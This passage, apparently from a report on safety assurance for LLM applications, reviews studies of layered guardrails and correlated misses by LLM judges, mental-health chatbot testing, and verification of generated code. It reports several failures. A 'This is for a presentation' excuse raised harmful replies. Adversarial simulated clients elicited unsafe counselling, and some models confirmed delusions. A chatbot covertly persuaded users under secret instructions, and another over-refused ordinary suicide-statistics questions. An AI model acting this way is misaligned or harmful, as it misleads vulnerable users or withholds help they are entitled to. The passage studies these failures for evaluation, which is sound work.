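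Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge-Augmented Reasoning for EUAIA Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs*, describe how such a layer could work. The application classifies each prompt with the detectors in use. It also periodically runs prompts through other combinations of detectors and compares their coverage and accuracy, so that the developer can change the combination or its thresholds. A separate process passes suspicious outputs to the developer, who decides which are serious enough to report. Their early prototype used simple detectors with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and they left code tasks and the evaluation of the components to future work. They require coverage of attacks to stay above "a predefined threshold" but give no figure for it.

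Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues built the two GSN cases as illustrations, drawing on discussion and a review of common attacks. The cases list kinds of evidence, such as tests for changed behaviour, but contain no measured results for a deployed application and no acceptance criterion. A reviewer could use them to decide what evidence to request from a developer, but not to approve an application.

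The two cases also cover less than their definition of adversarial input implies. The definition includes honest questions that lead to bad answers, but most of the guardrails in the language case are designed to detect signs of an attack. A perplexity filter does not protect a patient who asks an honest question about methotrexate and gets the wrong dose. The cases also assume a pretrained model with no further training.

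The legal part describes EU law as it stood in 2024, before the high-risk rules were postponed. The group expected technical standards within a few years, but the European Parliament notes that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

### Testing the layered argument

Several layers of guardrails should stop more harmful inputs than one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review written for governments, therefore suggests "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence". However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth."

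Suppose three filters each miss 10% of harmful inputs. If their misses are independent, so a miss by one filter doesn't make a miss by another more likely, the three together let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, of those inputs. This assumes that every input passes through all three filters, that the 10% miss rate holds for the inputs the application receives, and that the filters share no blind spot. The table shows how the result changes when one of these assumptions fails.

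| Situation | Let through, out of 10,000 harmful inputs |
|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 10 |
| A tenth of the inputs arrive in uploaded files that one filter does not read | 19 |
| Attackers switch to a kind of input that one filter never catches | 100 |
| All three filters share a blind spot covering 5% of harmful inputs | 501 |
| The developer adds a fourth filter with the same blind spot | 500 |

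The shared blind spot does by far the most damage, and testing the filters separately would not reveal it, because each filter would still miss 10% overall, as in the first row. To detect it, the developers have to run the same inputs through all the filters and count how many get past every one.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two filters that examine the same input. If their miss rates are p₁ and p₂, the share that both miss is

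p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent. With miss rates of 10%, the formula reduces to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. The shared blind spot in the table gives any two of the filters a correlation of about 0.47, so together they miss 5.3% of harmful inputs instead of 1%.

Correlations of this size occur in practice. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that review an AI agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. Two LLM judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked. The two judges both missed the same 5.2% of actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. Using a judge from a different company did not clearly reduce the overlap. One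 explanation is that some dangerous actions are hard for any judge to recognise. Depending on the method, Yang could attribute between 32% and 62% of the excess shared misses to this difficulty.

Yang got better results by combining one of the judges with 174 fixed rules that search the text of an action for suspicious patterns. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, but the rules and the judge together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. This supports combining an LLM judge with code analysis rather than with a second judge. Yang detected no correlation between the rules' misses and the judge's, but the formal tests were too weak to rule one out. The tests also included no attackers who adapted to the safeguards. The rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a collection involving cloud systems, which they were not designed for.

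Yang also found that the results depended on what counts as a miss. One judge often referred actions to a human reviewer. It missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if referrals count as catches, and 9.8% if they don't. A developer can use the lower figure only with evidence that a reviewer exists and stops the actions the judge refers.

Miss rates can also change completely with the type of attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a filter that looks for improbable text, like the perplexity filter in the language case. It blocked every prompt that ended in a machine-generated string and none of 100 fluent attack prompts. Averaging these results would be pointless because an attacker can choose to use fluent prompts.

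Layers can also interfere with each other. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a small, weakly protected open model with different combinations of safeguards. They tested six safeguards separately and predicted that 47% of attacks would get past all six together, but 57% did. Adding a guard model cut the figure to 2%. The guard model alone let through only 3%, so the other six added little protection, but they increased refusals of harmless prompts. The full set refused 83 of 100, compared with 60 predicted from the separate tests and 26 for the guard model alone. These percentages apply to an old model and a particular attack, but deployers still have good reason to test the assembled application on both harmful and legitimate requests.

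Shared blind spots can also undermine the code case, even though its layers look more varied. If one LLM writes a program, its tests and the review, it may miss the same flaw all three times. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment with twelve models and 224 programming problems, in which programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent failures. A developer who offers passing tests as evidence should therefore also record who or what wrote the tests, and from which specification.

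## Conversational assistants: whether test conversations represent real ones

Test results describe only the inputs that testers chose, so a chatbot's assurance case has to include an argument that the results also apply to conversations that users may start on any topic. Test evidence represents a context of use when the test cases resemble real ones in every respect that affects the hazard and the testers know how common each kind of case is in real use. The airport chatbot's 400 test questions, written in full English sentences, did not resemble what passengers type.

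A test can also contain realistic cases in the wrong proportions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot misses 1% of users who say outright that they want to die and 20% of those who only hint at it. A test with equal numbers of both gives a miss rate of 10.5%. If nine in ten at-risk users only hint, the rate in real use is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 20%, or 18.1%. Testers can include extra rare cases if they weight the miss rate for each kind of case by its share of real use.

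Representative tests are harder to write for conversation than for most tasks, because users can raise any subject in any wording, and harm can build up over many turns that each look acceptable alone. The right reply also depends on who is asking. If a student writing an essay asks how many people die by suicide each year, the student needs a number, but a man who asks the same question after just losing his job may need someone to ask how he is.

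### Hazards of four kinds of assistant

A company helpdesk has the narrowest range of subjects. Its main hazard is that a customer acts on a false statement about the company's own rules. This happened in Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's policy, on another page of its website, did not allow claims after travel. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the exchange took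 place before ChatGPT's release, so the case illustrates the hazard but is not evidence about LLMs. A company can test for this hazard fairly well, because it has a written policy to compare the replies with and records of what customers have asked.

People ask a general assistant about anything, so each hazard is rare among its conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report that 0.04% of the conversations on their general-purpose chatbot concerned abortion and 0.3% immigration. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 conversations would include about four on abortion. Testers therefore have to seek out the dangerous subjects, then use records of real conversations to find out how common they are.

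A companion chatbot acts as a friend or partner, and the hazard can lie in the relationship itself. Every message may be kind while the user sleeps less, sees fewer people and finds it harder to stop. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities, one about the dangers of AI and one about chatbot addiction. Difficulties with self-control, including dependence, neglected relationships and relapse, formed the largest group of themes, at about 39% of the posts they categorised. People often join such communities because something has gone wrong, so the posts are good evidence that the hazard exists and of how users describe it, but not of how many companion users it affects.

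A mental-health assistant shares the companion's hazards, and many of its users are already unwell when they start using it. It may miss a crisis or agree with a delusion. It may also over-refuse, declining or deflecting a request it should have answered. Over-refusal is mostly a nuisance at a helpdesk, but a person who finally says she wants to hurt herself and gets a stock message and a closed conversation may not ask for help again. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which abrupt refusals themselves caused distress.

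### Single prompts

The easiest evidence to collect comes from a fixed list of prompts. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) ran four published lists on Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, and on general-purpose models from several other developers. They tested the models alone, without the separate risk classifier and crisis banner that the Ash product includes.

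On two of the lists, nearly every reply from every model passed, so those lists no longer separate good models from better ones. A third contains 30 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. An LLM judge rated 6.2% of Ash's replies as harmful, compared with 17% to 52% for the six other models. When the testers added the sentence "This is for a presentation", Ash's figure rose to 12.3%, and on the self-harm prompts alone it rose from 0.4% to 10%. The list does not measure how often real users supply an excuse of this kind.

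The fourth list has 30 questions related to suicide, which clinicians had sorted by risk. For each, the testers recorded whether the model gave the information requested. Ash almost never answered the highest-risk questions. But it also answered the four lowest-risk ones, such as how many people in the United States die by suicide each year, only about 5% of the time, while all three GPT-5 models answered them every time. Asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, Ash gave a direct answer in 25 of 100 runs, compared with 74 to 100 for the other models. When the user reported having such thoughts and asked for advice, Ash did better than the other models, giving 93 direct answers compared with 60 to 80 for each of them.

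Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that Ash's low figures could reflect sensible caution or indiscriminate avoidance, and that clinicians would have to grade the replies to find out. A test that counted only harmful content would score every deflection as a success, so a deployer who uses prompt lists needs to include harmless and borderline questions alongside the dangerous ones. The list is then a good way to compare two versions of an application under identical conditions, though it can't show how the application behaves ten turns into a conversation.

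### Simulated users

Researchers have an LLM play the user to test longer conversations without putting patients at risk. This also lets them change one feature of a conversation and keep the rest roughly the same. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test whether chatbots can acknowledge a user's distress without agreeing with the delusion, as clinicians who treat psychosis try to do.

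The researchers drew on 40 reported cases to create 30 fictional people, some of whom believed, for example, that the chatbot was a god or that they had a spiritual mission. Each person had 16-turn conversations in two versions, one with the delusion and one without. In both, the person's distress grew until they talked of harming themselves or others. Six models had 4,200 conversations in total, and an LLM judge scored each turn.

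In the versions without a delusion, every model confirmed a delusional idea in fewer than 6% of turns. In the versions with one, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 stayed below 5%, but Llama-3.3-70B reached 41% and three smaller open models reached 53% to 61%. The smaller models also directed people to sources of help less often. OLMo-3-7B did so at least once during the dangerous final phase in 66% of conversations without a delusion and 22% of those with one.

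When the researchers told each of these models to assess the user before replying, it rated the distress as moderate in at least 88% of the final turns, with or without a delusion, but OLMo-3-7B and the others did not adjust their replies accordingly. This is an undercutting defeater for any argument that uses a model's accuracy at detecting distress as evidence that its response will be safe. Asking the models to look for delusions and giving them guidance on how to respond reduced their agreement with the delusions, but some models were poor at detecting them, and OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional turns.

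The two safest models also differed in how much they dismissed the user's emotions. On a scale from 0 to 2, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71 for this and GPT-5.5 scored 0.38. A deployer who looked only at agreement with delusions would find the two models equally good.

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) used simulated clients to search for the worst conversations they could produce with eight models. One LLM plays a client who steers the chatbot towards a particular failure, such as blaming the client or encouraging dependency. If the failure does not occur within ten turns, the software revises the client's approach and tries again, up to five times. The search succeeded in 91% to nearly 100% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 53% to 87% before any revision. Removing the multi-turn interaction cut the success rate from 98% to 16% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from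 92% to 15% for Llama 3.1. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest refusal rate, 86%, but the search still succeeded in 97% of cases.

The search's 97% success rate does not mean that 97% of clients would receive harmful replies, because the simulated client keeps trying until something goes wrong and the threshold for failure is low, at 2 on a severity scale of 1 to 5. In one example at that level, a client claims that overdoses are not really dangerous, and the counsellor asks what makes them feel that way but does not correct them. Human raters agreed least on failures of this type. The search does establish that such failures exist and that single-turn tests miss many of them.

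Neither experiment can show the proportions in real use. Aquilina and colleagues had a single LLM play all their users, and they concede that its messages are more stylised than real ones. The speed at which distress grew made almost no difference to their results. The same may be true of real patients, or it may result from how one LLM imitates them.

### Counting missed risk in real conversations

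Stamatis and colleagues randomly sampled real conversations from Ash users who had agreed to share their data, taking 10,000 from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. The live product has two safeguards against suicide and self-harm. The model can suggest a crisis line, and a separate classifier checks the user's messages and displays a banner with crisis resources when it detects a risk. The researchers counted a miss when a user was at risk and neither safeguard offered crisis resources.

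An LLM judge read each conversation four times. Psychologists then reviewed those that the judge had flagged and the classifier had not.

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of those, the classifier also detected | 300 | 156 |
| Psychologists reviewed the rest | 276 | 68 |
| Psychologists confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 |
| User received no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

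The columns are not directly comparable because the threshold for review changed. In September, one flag in four readings was enough to send a conversation for review. This produced more work than the reviewers could sustain, so in December it took three flags.

The paper reports a failure rate of 3 in 800, or 0.38%. The 800 are all the conversations that the judge flagged, and many of those involved no risk, since the psychologists rejected 264 of the 344 they read. The paper's description of its methods defines the rate as a share of the cases that clinicians confirmed, which would make it 3 in 80, or 3.75%, although those 80 were hard cases that the classifier had already missed. If everything the classifier detected was a real risk, the rate among all the at-risk conversations the audit found was 3 in 536, or 0.56%. An assurance case that cites one of these rates has to state the denominator.

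All three figures leave out conversations that the judge failed to flag. To look for these, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing the judge's or the classifier's results. They found six users at risk. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had given each of them crisis resources. From zero misses in 600, Stamatis and colleagues calculate with 95% confidence that misses occur in at most 0.5% of all conversations. But only six of the 600 conversations, or 1%, involved a risk, so a miss rate of 0.5% would mean missing about half the people in danger.

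The audit also measured only part of what makes care good. A reply with a crisis number counted as a success whatever else it said, and nobody checked what happened to the users afterwards. In one of the three misses, Ash calmed a user who wanted to self-harm but gave no crisis number, and the user later wrote that the urge had gone away. Stamatis and colleagues themselves warn against judging safety only by whether a hotline appears. The audit did not cover delusions, dependency, or over-refusal in live use.

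Still, real conversations contain things that test designers are unlikely to invent. One user had explained a private code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and the strength of the urge. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the message, but the model interpreted it correctly and offered crisis resources. Live monitoring can find such cases and can continue after release, but it covers only existing users and failures that somebody has built a detector for. Clinicians can judge whether a reply was appropriate, but they can review only hundreds of conversations, not millions.

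Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, and the company helped fund the research of a fifth. They counted all three misses against the product despite the mitigating details. But outsiders cannot repeat the count because the transcripts are private, for good reason, and the code of the live safety systems is also private. A regulator could reasonably ask for independent clinicians to reread a sample of the transcripts under confidentiality.

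### Weeks and months of use

A 16-turn test is too short to show whether people become dependent on a chatbot. Changes in habits, beliefs and relationships take longer, and the natural way to study them is a trial comparing people who use the application with people who use something else. The length of such a trial can be misleading, as an experiment on political persuasion shows.

Chatbots are very persuasive in conversations that researchers set up to test persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 6,923 people in which AI was more persuasive than even champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results might suggest that weeks of exposure to such a system would have a large effect.

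Velez and colleagues tested this with 3,160 American voters, who first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version, and part of that group finished with one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was detectable but only about a tenth as large as the open one.

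Part of the explanation is that the eight weeks contained little persuasion. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks only a third of the participants had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to the home page. By the end 40% had still never encountered it. When the chatbot did bring it up, it spent a median of 54 words on it per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. But people with more openings for the subject received more than twice as many persuasive conversations and were no more persuaded, so rarity was not the whole explanation. The brevity of the mentions also seems to matter, with a passing remark being much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

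For an assurance case, "patients used the assistant for eight weeks without harm" is therefore weak evidence unless the deployer also recorded how often the hazardous behaviour occurred, who was exposed to it and how strong it was. Multiplying the effect of one intense conversation by the number of days would be just as wrong. The experiment provides no reassurance about companion chatbots, because basic income rarely comes up in ordinary chat, whereas a lonely person's companion may offer affection in every conversation. A trial of dependency would have to record hours of use and what the chatbot said, and measure sleep, contact with friends and the ability to stop using it.

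### Making parts of the claim testable

The claim that a chatbot "responds appropriately to people in distress" has to be broken into smaller claims before anyone can test it. *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)* (Aftab, 2025), a University of York doctoral thesis, breaks down the safety claim for an agent that calculates insulin doses for women with diabetes in pregnancy. Its GSN case covers the hazard that the agent recommends a wrong dose and the hazard that it fails to give one, which includes over-refusal.

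For the wrong-dose hazard, one goal is that the agent rejects values outside the clinically plausible range, supported by a report of software tests. Another is that it interprets messages with a minimum accuracy. But the agent can be confidently wrong about a plausible value, for instance after confusing two units, and the user may miss the error when confirming the value. Aftab therefore includes a goal for managing the agent's uncertainty and marks it "undeveloped" because no mechanism supports it yet.

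The thesis then applies the method to an agent that phones patients of England's National Health Service after cataract surgery and asks about five symptoms, such as severe pain and flashing lights. For each flow of information, the analyst considers what would happen if it were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong. For example, if the agent skips the question about flashing lights, a detached retina may go unnoticed. Three people who knew the system or the clinical pathway assessed the results in interviews, which is a modest test of the method. Both agents sort what patients say into categories that their designers chose, and Aftab does not claim that the approach works for LLMs. It seems most likely to work for LLM applications that also have a fixed duty, such as a question they must ask.

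Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, attempt something similar for free conversation. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settled four rules for a chatbot's replies:

- In a crisis or a conversation about self-harm, the reply includes a recognised crisis resource.
- If the user's condition is moderately severe or worse, the reply refers them to a licensed professional.
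- The reply never gives a dose or instructions for taking a medicine it names.
- In a conversation about self-harm or disordered eating, the reply gives no numerical target and does not approve of the behaviour.

An LLM reads the user's message and the chatbot's reply and answers fifteen factual questions about them. A text search supplies a sixteenth fact, whether the reply contains 988 or 911, the US crisis and emergency numbers. Fixed rules then turn these facts into a verdict, which can be to send the reply unchanged, add a referral or replace the reply. The researchers checked the rules for consistency over all 393,216 valid combinations of facts, but this check did not test whether the LLM got the facts right.

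The researchers also gave the same LLM the text of the rules and asked it to judge the replies directly. The two methods agreed on only 104 of 294 conversations. Of 65 replies that contained a crisis number, the LLM judge marked 55 as lacking a crisis resource. When the researchers asked the same model whether those 55 replies contained a resource, it correctly found one in 54, so it could detect the resources but had misapplied the rule. The judge did raise fewer false crisis alarms than the rules, on 23 of 81 harmless messages compared with 39. Each method missed 2 of 13 real crises.

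The rules' main drawback is over-refusal. Lyu and colleagues tried them on 500 health questions that sound risky but that most guard models had rated harmless. After the rules and the questions put to the LLM were revised, the share of blocked replies rose from 6% to 16%. The system records the facts behind every verdict, so the researchers could trace the cause. The new wording of the questions to the LLM, rather than the clinicians' change to the rules, accounted for 44 of the 50 extra blocks. With that wording, the LLM left more facts undecided, and the system treats an undecided fact as the dangerous answer. The clinicians saw this effect and chose to keep the cautious setting. Only 56 of the 500 replies passed unaltered, and Lyu and colleagues conclude that the system is not ready for users. It also examines one exchange at a time, so it would miss a risk that emerges over several messages.

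Rules like these are useful in an assurance case because a critic can dispute a specific fact, rule or documented decision by the clinicians, whereas an LLM judge gives only a verdict. The rules alone do not make a chatbot safe.

### A short argument for a mental-health assistant

Take an invented assistant that a clinic wants to offer to people on its waiting list for therapy. Part of its case might run as follows:

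- Goal 1: The assistant is acceptably safe for supporting adults with low mood while they wait for therapy.
- Context: Patients write to it in English at any hour, and no member of staff reads along. A separate classifier can display a crisis number.
- Strategy: Argue over the four hazards that the clinic's staff identified.
- Goal 2, missed crisis: A patient who reveals a risk of self-harm, openly or indirectly, receives a route to human help in the same conversation. Evidence: clinicians' review of all flagged conversations and a random sample of the others from a supervised pilot. Defeater: the random sample contained only four patients at risk.
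- Goal 3, agreement with a delusion: The assistant acknowledges distress without confirming a false belief. Evidence: matched simulated conversations with and without delusions, using the clinic's own instructions and model. Defeater: the simulations lasted 16 turns, and some pilot patients wrote hundreds of messages.
- Goal 4, over-refusal: The assistant answers ordinary questions about illness, treatment and suicide, and keeps talking when a patient mentions self-harm. Evidence: clinicians' ratings of its replies to harmless and borderline questions. Defeater: staff wrote the questions, and patients who gave up after a deflection never complained.
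- Goal 5, dependency: Patients do not withdraw from treatment or from other people because of the assistant. Evidence: a questionnaire after eight weeks. Defeater: half the patients had used the assistant fewer than three times.

To address the defeaters to Goals 2 and 5, the clinic would need more evidence of the same kind, from more patients at risk and from people who use the assistant heavily. For Goal 3, it could run longer simulations and have clinicians read the longest real conversations. For Goal 4, it could phone patients whose conversations ended soon after a refusal, since complaints and satisfaction scores would not identify them.

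Goals 2 and 4 also conflict. If the clinic makes the classifier more sensitive to catch more crises, the assistant will probably interrupt more harmless conversations. The clinic therefore has to measure missed crises and refusals on the same configuration, and measure both again whenever it adjusts for either one. Otherwise it could report a low rate of missed crises from a cautious version and a low rate of refusals from a permissive one, although no patient used an assistant with both low rates.

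Goals 1 and 5 are unsupported until somebody answers the defeater to Goal 5. Evidence about dependency takes months to collect, and the clinic can't gather it without letting patients use the assistant. The clinic could narrow Goal 1 to a twelve-week trial in which a member of staff phones every patient weekly and the clinic records how much each one uses the assistant. The narrower claim is easier to support because someone would notice a patient withdrawing. The clinic would need a new argument before it stopped the calls.

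## Code generation: checking the output against a specification

Most generated code can be tested, analysed or proved correct before it has any effect, whereas the clinic in the last example could learn about dependency only by letting patients use its assistant. Checking code requires a specification, a precise statement of what the output must do. For the tablet dispenser, this is the rule against a second dose of methotrexate within 168 hours, and its makers can hold back an update until they are satisfied that it follows the rule.

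Whether an output can be checked depends on the property being checked as well as the output. The dispenser's engineers can check the 168-hour rule before release, but they can't check in the same way whether an elderly patient will misread the display.

### Qualifying the tool or verifying its output

For decades, engineers in aviation and the car industry have used programs that write other programs. They can either qualify the tool, which means showing that it is reliable enough that not everything it produces has to be checked, or verify each output, regardless of what wrote it.

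In aviation, the software standard DO-178C requires a tool to be qualified if it eliminates, reduces or automates work that the standard requires and nobody verifies the tool's output. A companion standard, DO-330, sets out how to qualify it. The requirements are stricter for a code generator, which can put an error into the aircraft's software, than for a testing tool, which can only fail to find one. A generator for the most critical software must meet the strictest of five levels, where DO-330's requirements are about as demanding as DO-178C's for flight software. The tool's developers need written requirements, a documented design, tests that trace back to the requirements, and version control.

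The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, has manufacturers consider whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error or leave one undetected, and how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or catch it. If they can be highly confident of catching it, the tool needs no qualification. Otherwise they can qualify it using experience with the tool, an assessment of how its maker developed it, validation tests, or proof that the maker followed a safety standard.

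An LLM could hardly qualify as a code generator for critical software, because it has no written requirements to trace tests to and its supplier may replace it next month. Freezing the version and removing the randomness would still leave it without requirements. The most rigorous way to justify trust in a tool is to prove it correct, as the developers of the C compiler CompCert did. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert among the landmarks of the field. The proof was possible because C programs and machine instructions have precise meanings, so the developers could define a correct translation exactly. Requests in English lack such precise meanings, so nobody could state the corresponding theorem for an LLM.

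Verifying the output avoids this problem. The evidence is about the program, so it remains valid if the supplier later changes the model. However, every new output needs checking. The checking tools may also need qualification, because a faulty checker can miss an error. But they are conventional programs with fixed behaviour, the kind of program the standards were written for.

Evidence about an output can come from tests, static analysis, human review or proof, listed roughly from weakest to strongest. However, a human reviewer is better able than any tool to notice that the specification itself is wrong.

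### Tests

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the specification. The dispenser's engineers might request a second dose after 24, 167 and 169 hours and expect two refusals and a release. These tests would catch the 24-hour error from the methotrexate example, but they would not show what happens when the clocks go back in autumn. Testing every input is rarely possible. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need 585 years to try them all.

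Fuzzing tests software by automatically generating vast numbers of random or malformed inputs and watching for crashes. It needs hardly any specification, because almost no program should crash. But it misses errors that don't cause a crash, so a dispenser that released methotrexate every day could pass any amount of fuzzing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures automated tools detect.

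### Static analysis

Static analysis examines a program's text without running it. It can search every generated program for known types of flaw, such as SQL injection.

Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, used it to compare seven LLM tools, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini. They asked each tool to write Python code for 81 tasks from a public collection. The tasks describe ordinary features that programmers often implement insecurely, such as a login page or a file upload. Each task is designed to invite one of 12 well-known types of flaw without mentioning the flaw in the prompt.

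The researchers found 995 flaws in the 567 programs. They rated 33% of the flaws critical and 65% high in severity. At least one flaw appeared in 73% of the programs from Amazon's CodeWhisperer and in 85% to 90% of those from each of the other tools.

The severity figures are less informative than they look. The researchers rated each type of flaw, not each program, using scores for known vulnerabilities of that type. Eleven of the 12 types they looked for are rated high or critical, so nearly any set of findings would have looked severe. About a quarter of the flaws also came from a single setting, a debugging mode in the web framework Flask. This mode can let an attacker run code if it is left on in a live application, but a programmer can turn it off with one line of code.

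The flaw rates describe 2024 models on tasks chosen to provoke flaws, so they can't be used as the error rate of a current coding assistant. The prompts also contained no information about the wider application, and the researchers didn't ask the models to correct their code. When the researchers added an instruction to "validate and sanitize the input" to one task, IBM's watsonx replaced an insecure seven-line program with a safer one of 36 lines. The researchers didn't have human programmers do the same tasks, but they cite earlier studies with conflicting findings on whether people write less secure code with an AI assistant.

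The most useful result for an assurance case is that the standard searches in CodeQL, the widely used analysis tool the researchers relied on, found no instances of six of the 12 types of flaw. The researchers had GPT-4o look for those six, and it reported 436 flaws, 44% of the total. Some may be false alarms, which Morkonda and colleagues acknowledge their methods can produce. Still, a developer who offers a clean scan as evidence has to state which types of flaw the scanner can find. A deployer could run the same tasks through its own model, instructions and scanners, then have security experts count the flaws that remain.

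### Human review and the count of reverted changes

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the shared code. An assurance case might cite this review as a check on generated code. The review's value depends on how carefully people read the code, and AI has greatly increased the amount they have to read.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

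The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39% to 21%. On about half of all pull requests, much as before, the only human review was approval without a comment.

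Yet the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that it can't rule out defects, incidents or code that is harder to maintain. It is even weaker evidence of safety, because somebody has to notice a problem before reverting a change, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years, especially when fewer people read the code. A team may also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. Revert counts don't reflect severity either, since a misaligned button and a wrong dose count the same.

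The share of pull requests that are reverted can also fall while the number of reverts rises. He and colleagues estimate that heavier AI use was associated with 1.4 times as many reverts per developer and 1.8 times as many pull requests, so the share fell by about a fifth. If every revert represents a period in which faulty code was live, users were exposed to more faults.

Human review of code has declined across many organisations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with AI use. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the others. Human reviews have also become less independent.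 According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, so a reviewer may miss the same errors as the author.

A record that someone approved a change is poor evidence that the change is safe. A deployer could get better evidence by planting known errors in a sample of pull requests and counting how many the reviewers catch at their usual workload.

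### FORGE: from generated code to checked models

A formal proof also covers inputs that no tester would think of, but few programmers can write one. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built FORGE, a system that has an LLM write Java and then checks the code with formal methods that the programmer never has to read. It works in seven phases:

1. The developers write a structured list of requirements.
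2. An LLM, in this case Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program in five stages, starting with the overall design. It must avoid Java features that the later phases cannot translate. Automatic checks confirm that the code compiles, follows these rules and has some part assigned to every requirement.
3. FORGE parses the code into a structured model.
4. It converts that model into a state machine, a description of the controller's modes and the events that move it from one to another.
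5. It generates three formal descriptions, one for each of three verification tools.
6. Dafny checks the conditions that must hold before and after each change of mode. FDR4 searches for states in which the controller can no longer respond or loops forever. Isabelle proves that certain properties always hold and that every mode has a way to continue. An audit then rejects proofs of statements that are trivially true.
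7. FORGE turns each failure into an instruction for correcting the Java, and the LLM tries again.

Wei and colleagues tried FORGE on controllers for a small ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. They ran FORGE five times for each controller, and all 15 runs passed every check after two or three attempts. None of 30 first drafts passed. In another 15 runs, the LLM received only the results of compiling and translating the code, and every final program failed at least one of the three verification tools. The LLM therefore needed feedback from these tools to pass their checks.

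The 30 first drafts were not necessarily all dangerous. Every draft for the ground robot contained a name that clashed with a reserved word, apparently in the formal languages, since the Java compiled. All ten drafts for the chemical detector failed to compile. In a later run, Isabelle rejected the detector's final mode because it contained no operations. The researchers describe this as harmless in the Java program, and the LLM fixed it by adding a step that does nothing.

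A more serious limit is that FORGE derives the formal descriptions from the generated Java. If the LLM wrote 24 hours instead of the required 168, the error would apparently carry over into the descriptions. The tools could then prove that the dispenser never gets stuck, even though it would release a dose every day instead of every week. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their check against the requirements finds missing code but not incorrect code.

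They call their results a step toward certification, which they say would also require evidence about the development process, tool qualification, validation of the requirements, independence, version and configuration control, and a review of the assurance case. They have not yet shown that FORGE's translations preserve the meaning of the Java. Until they do, they say, a human engineer can review and trace the evidence but should not trust it unexamined. FORGE thus shifts the need for qualification from the LLM to the translators and verification tools, which at least behave the same way each time.

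### Proofs for 123 libraries

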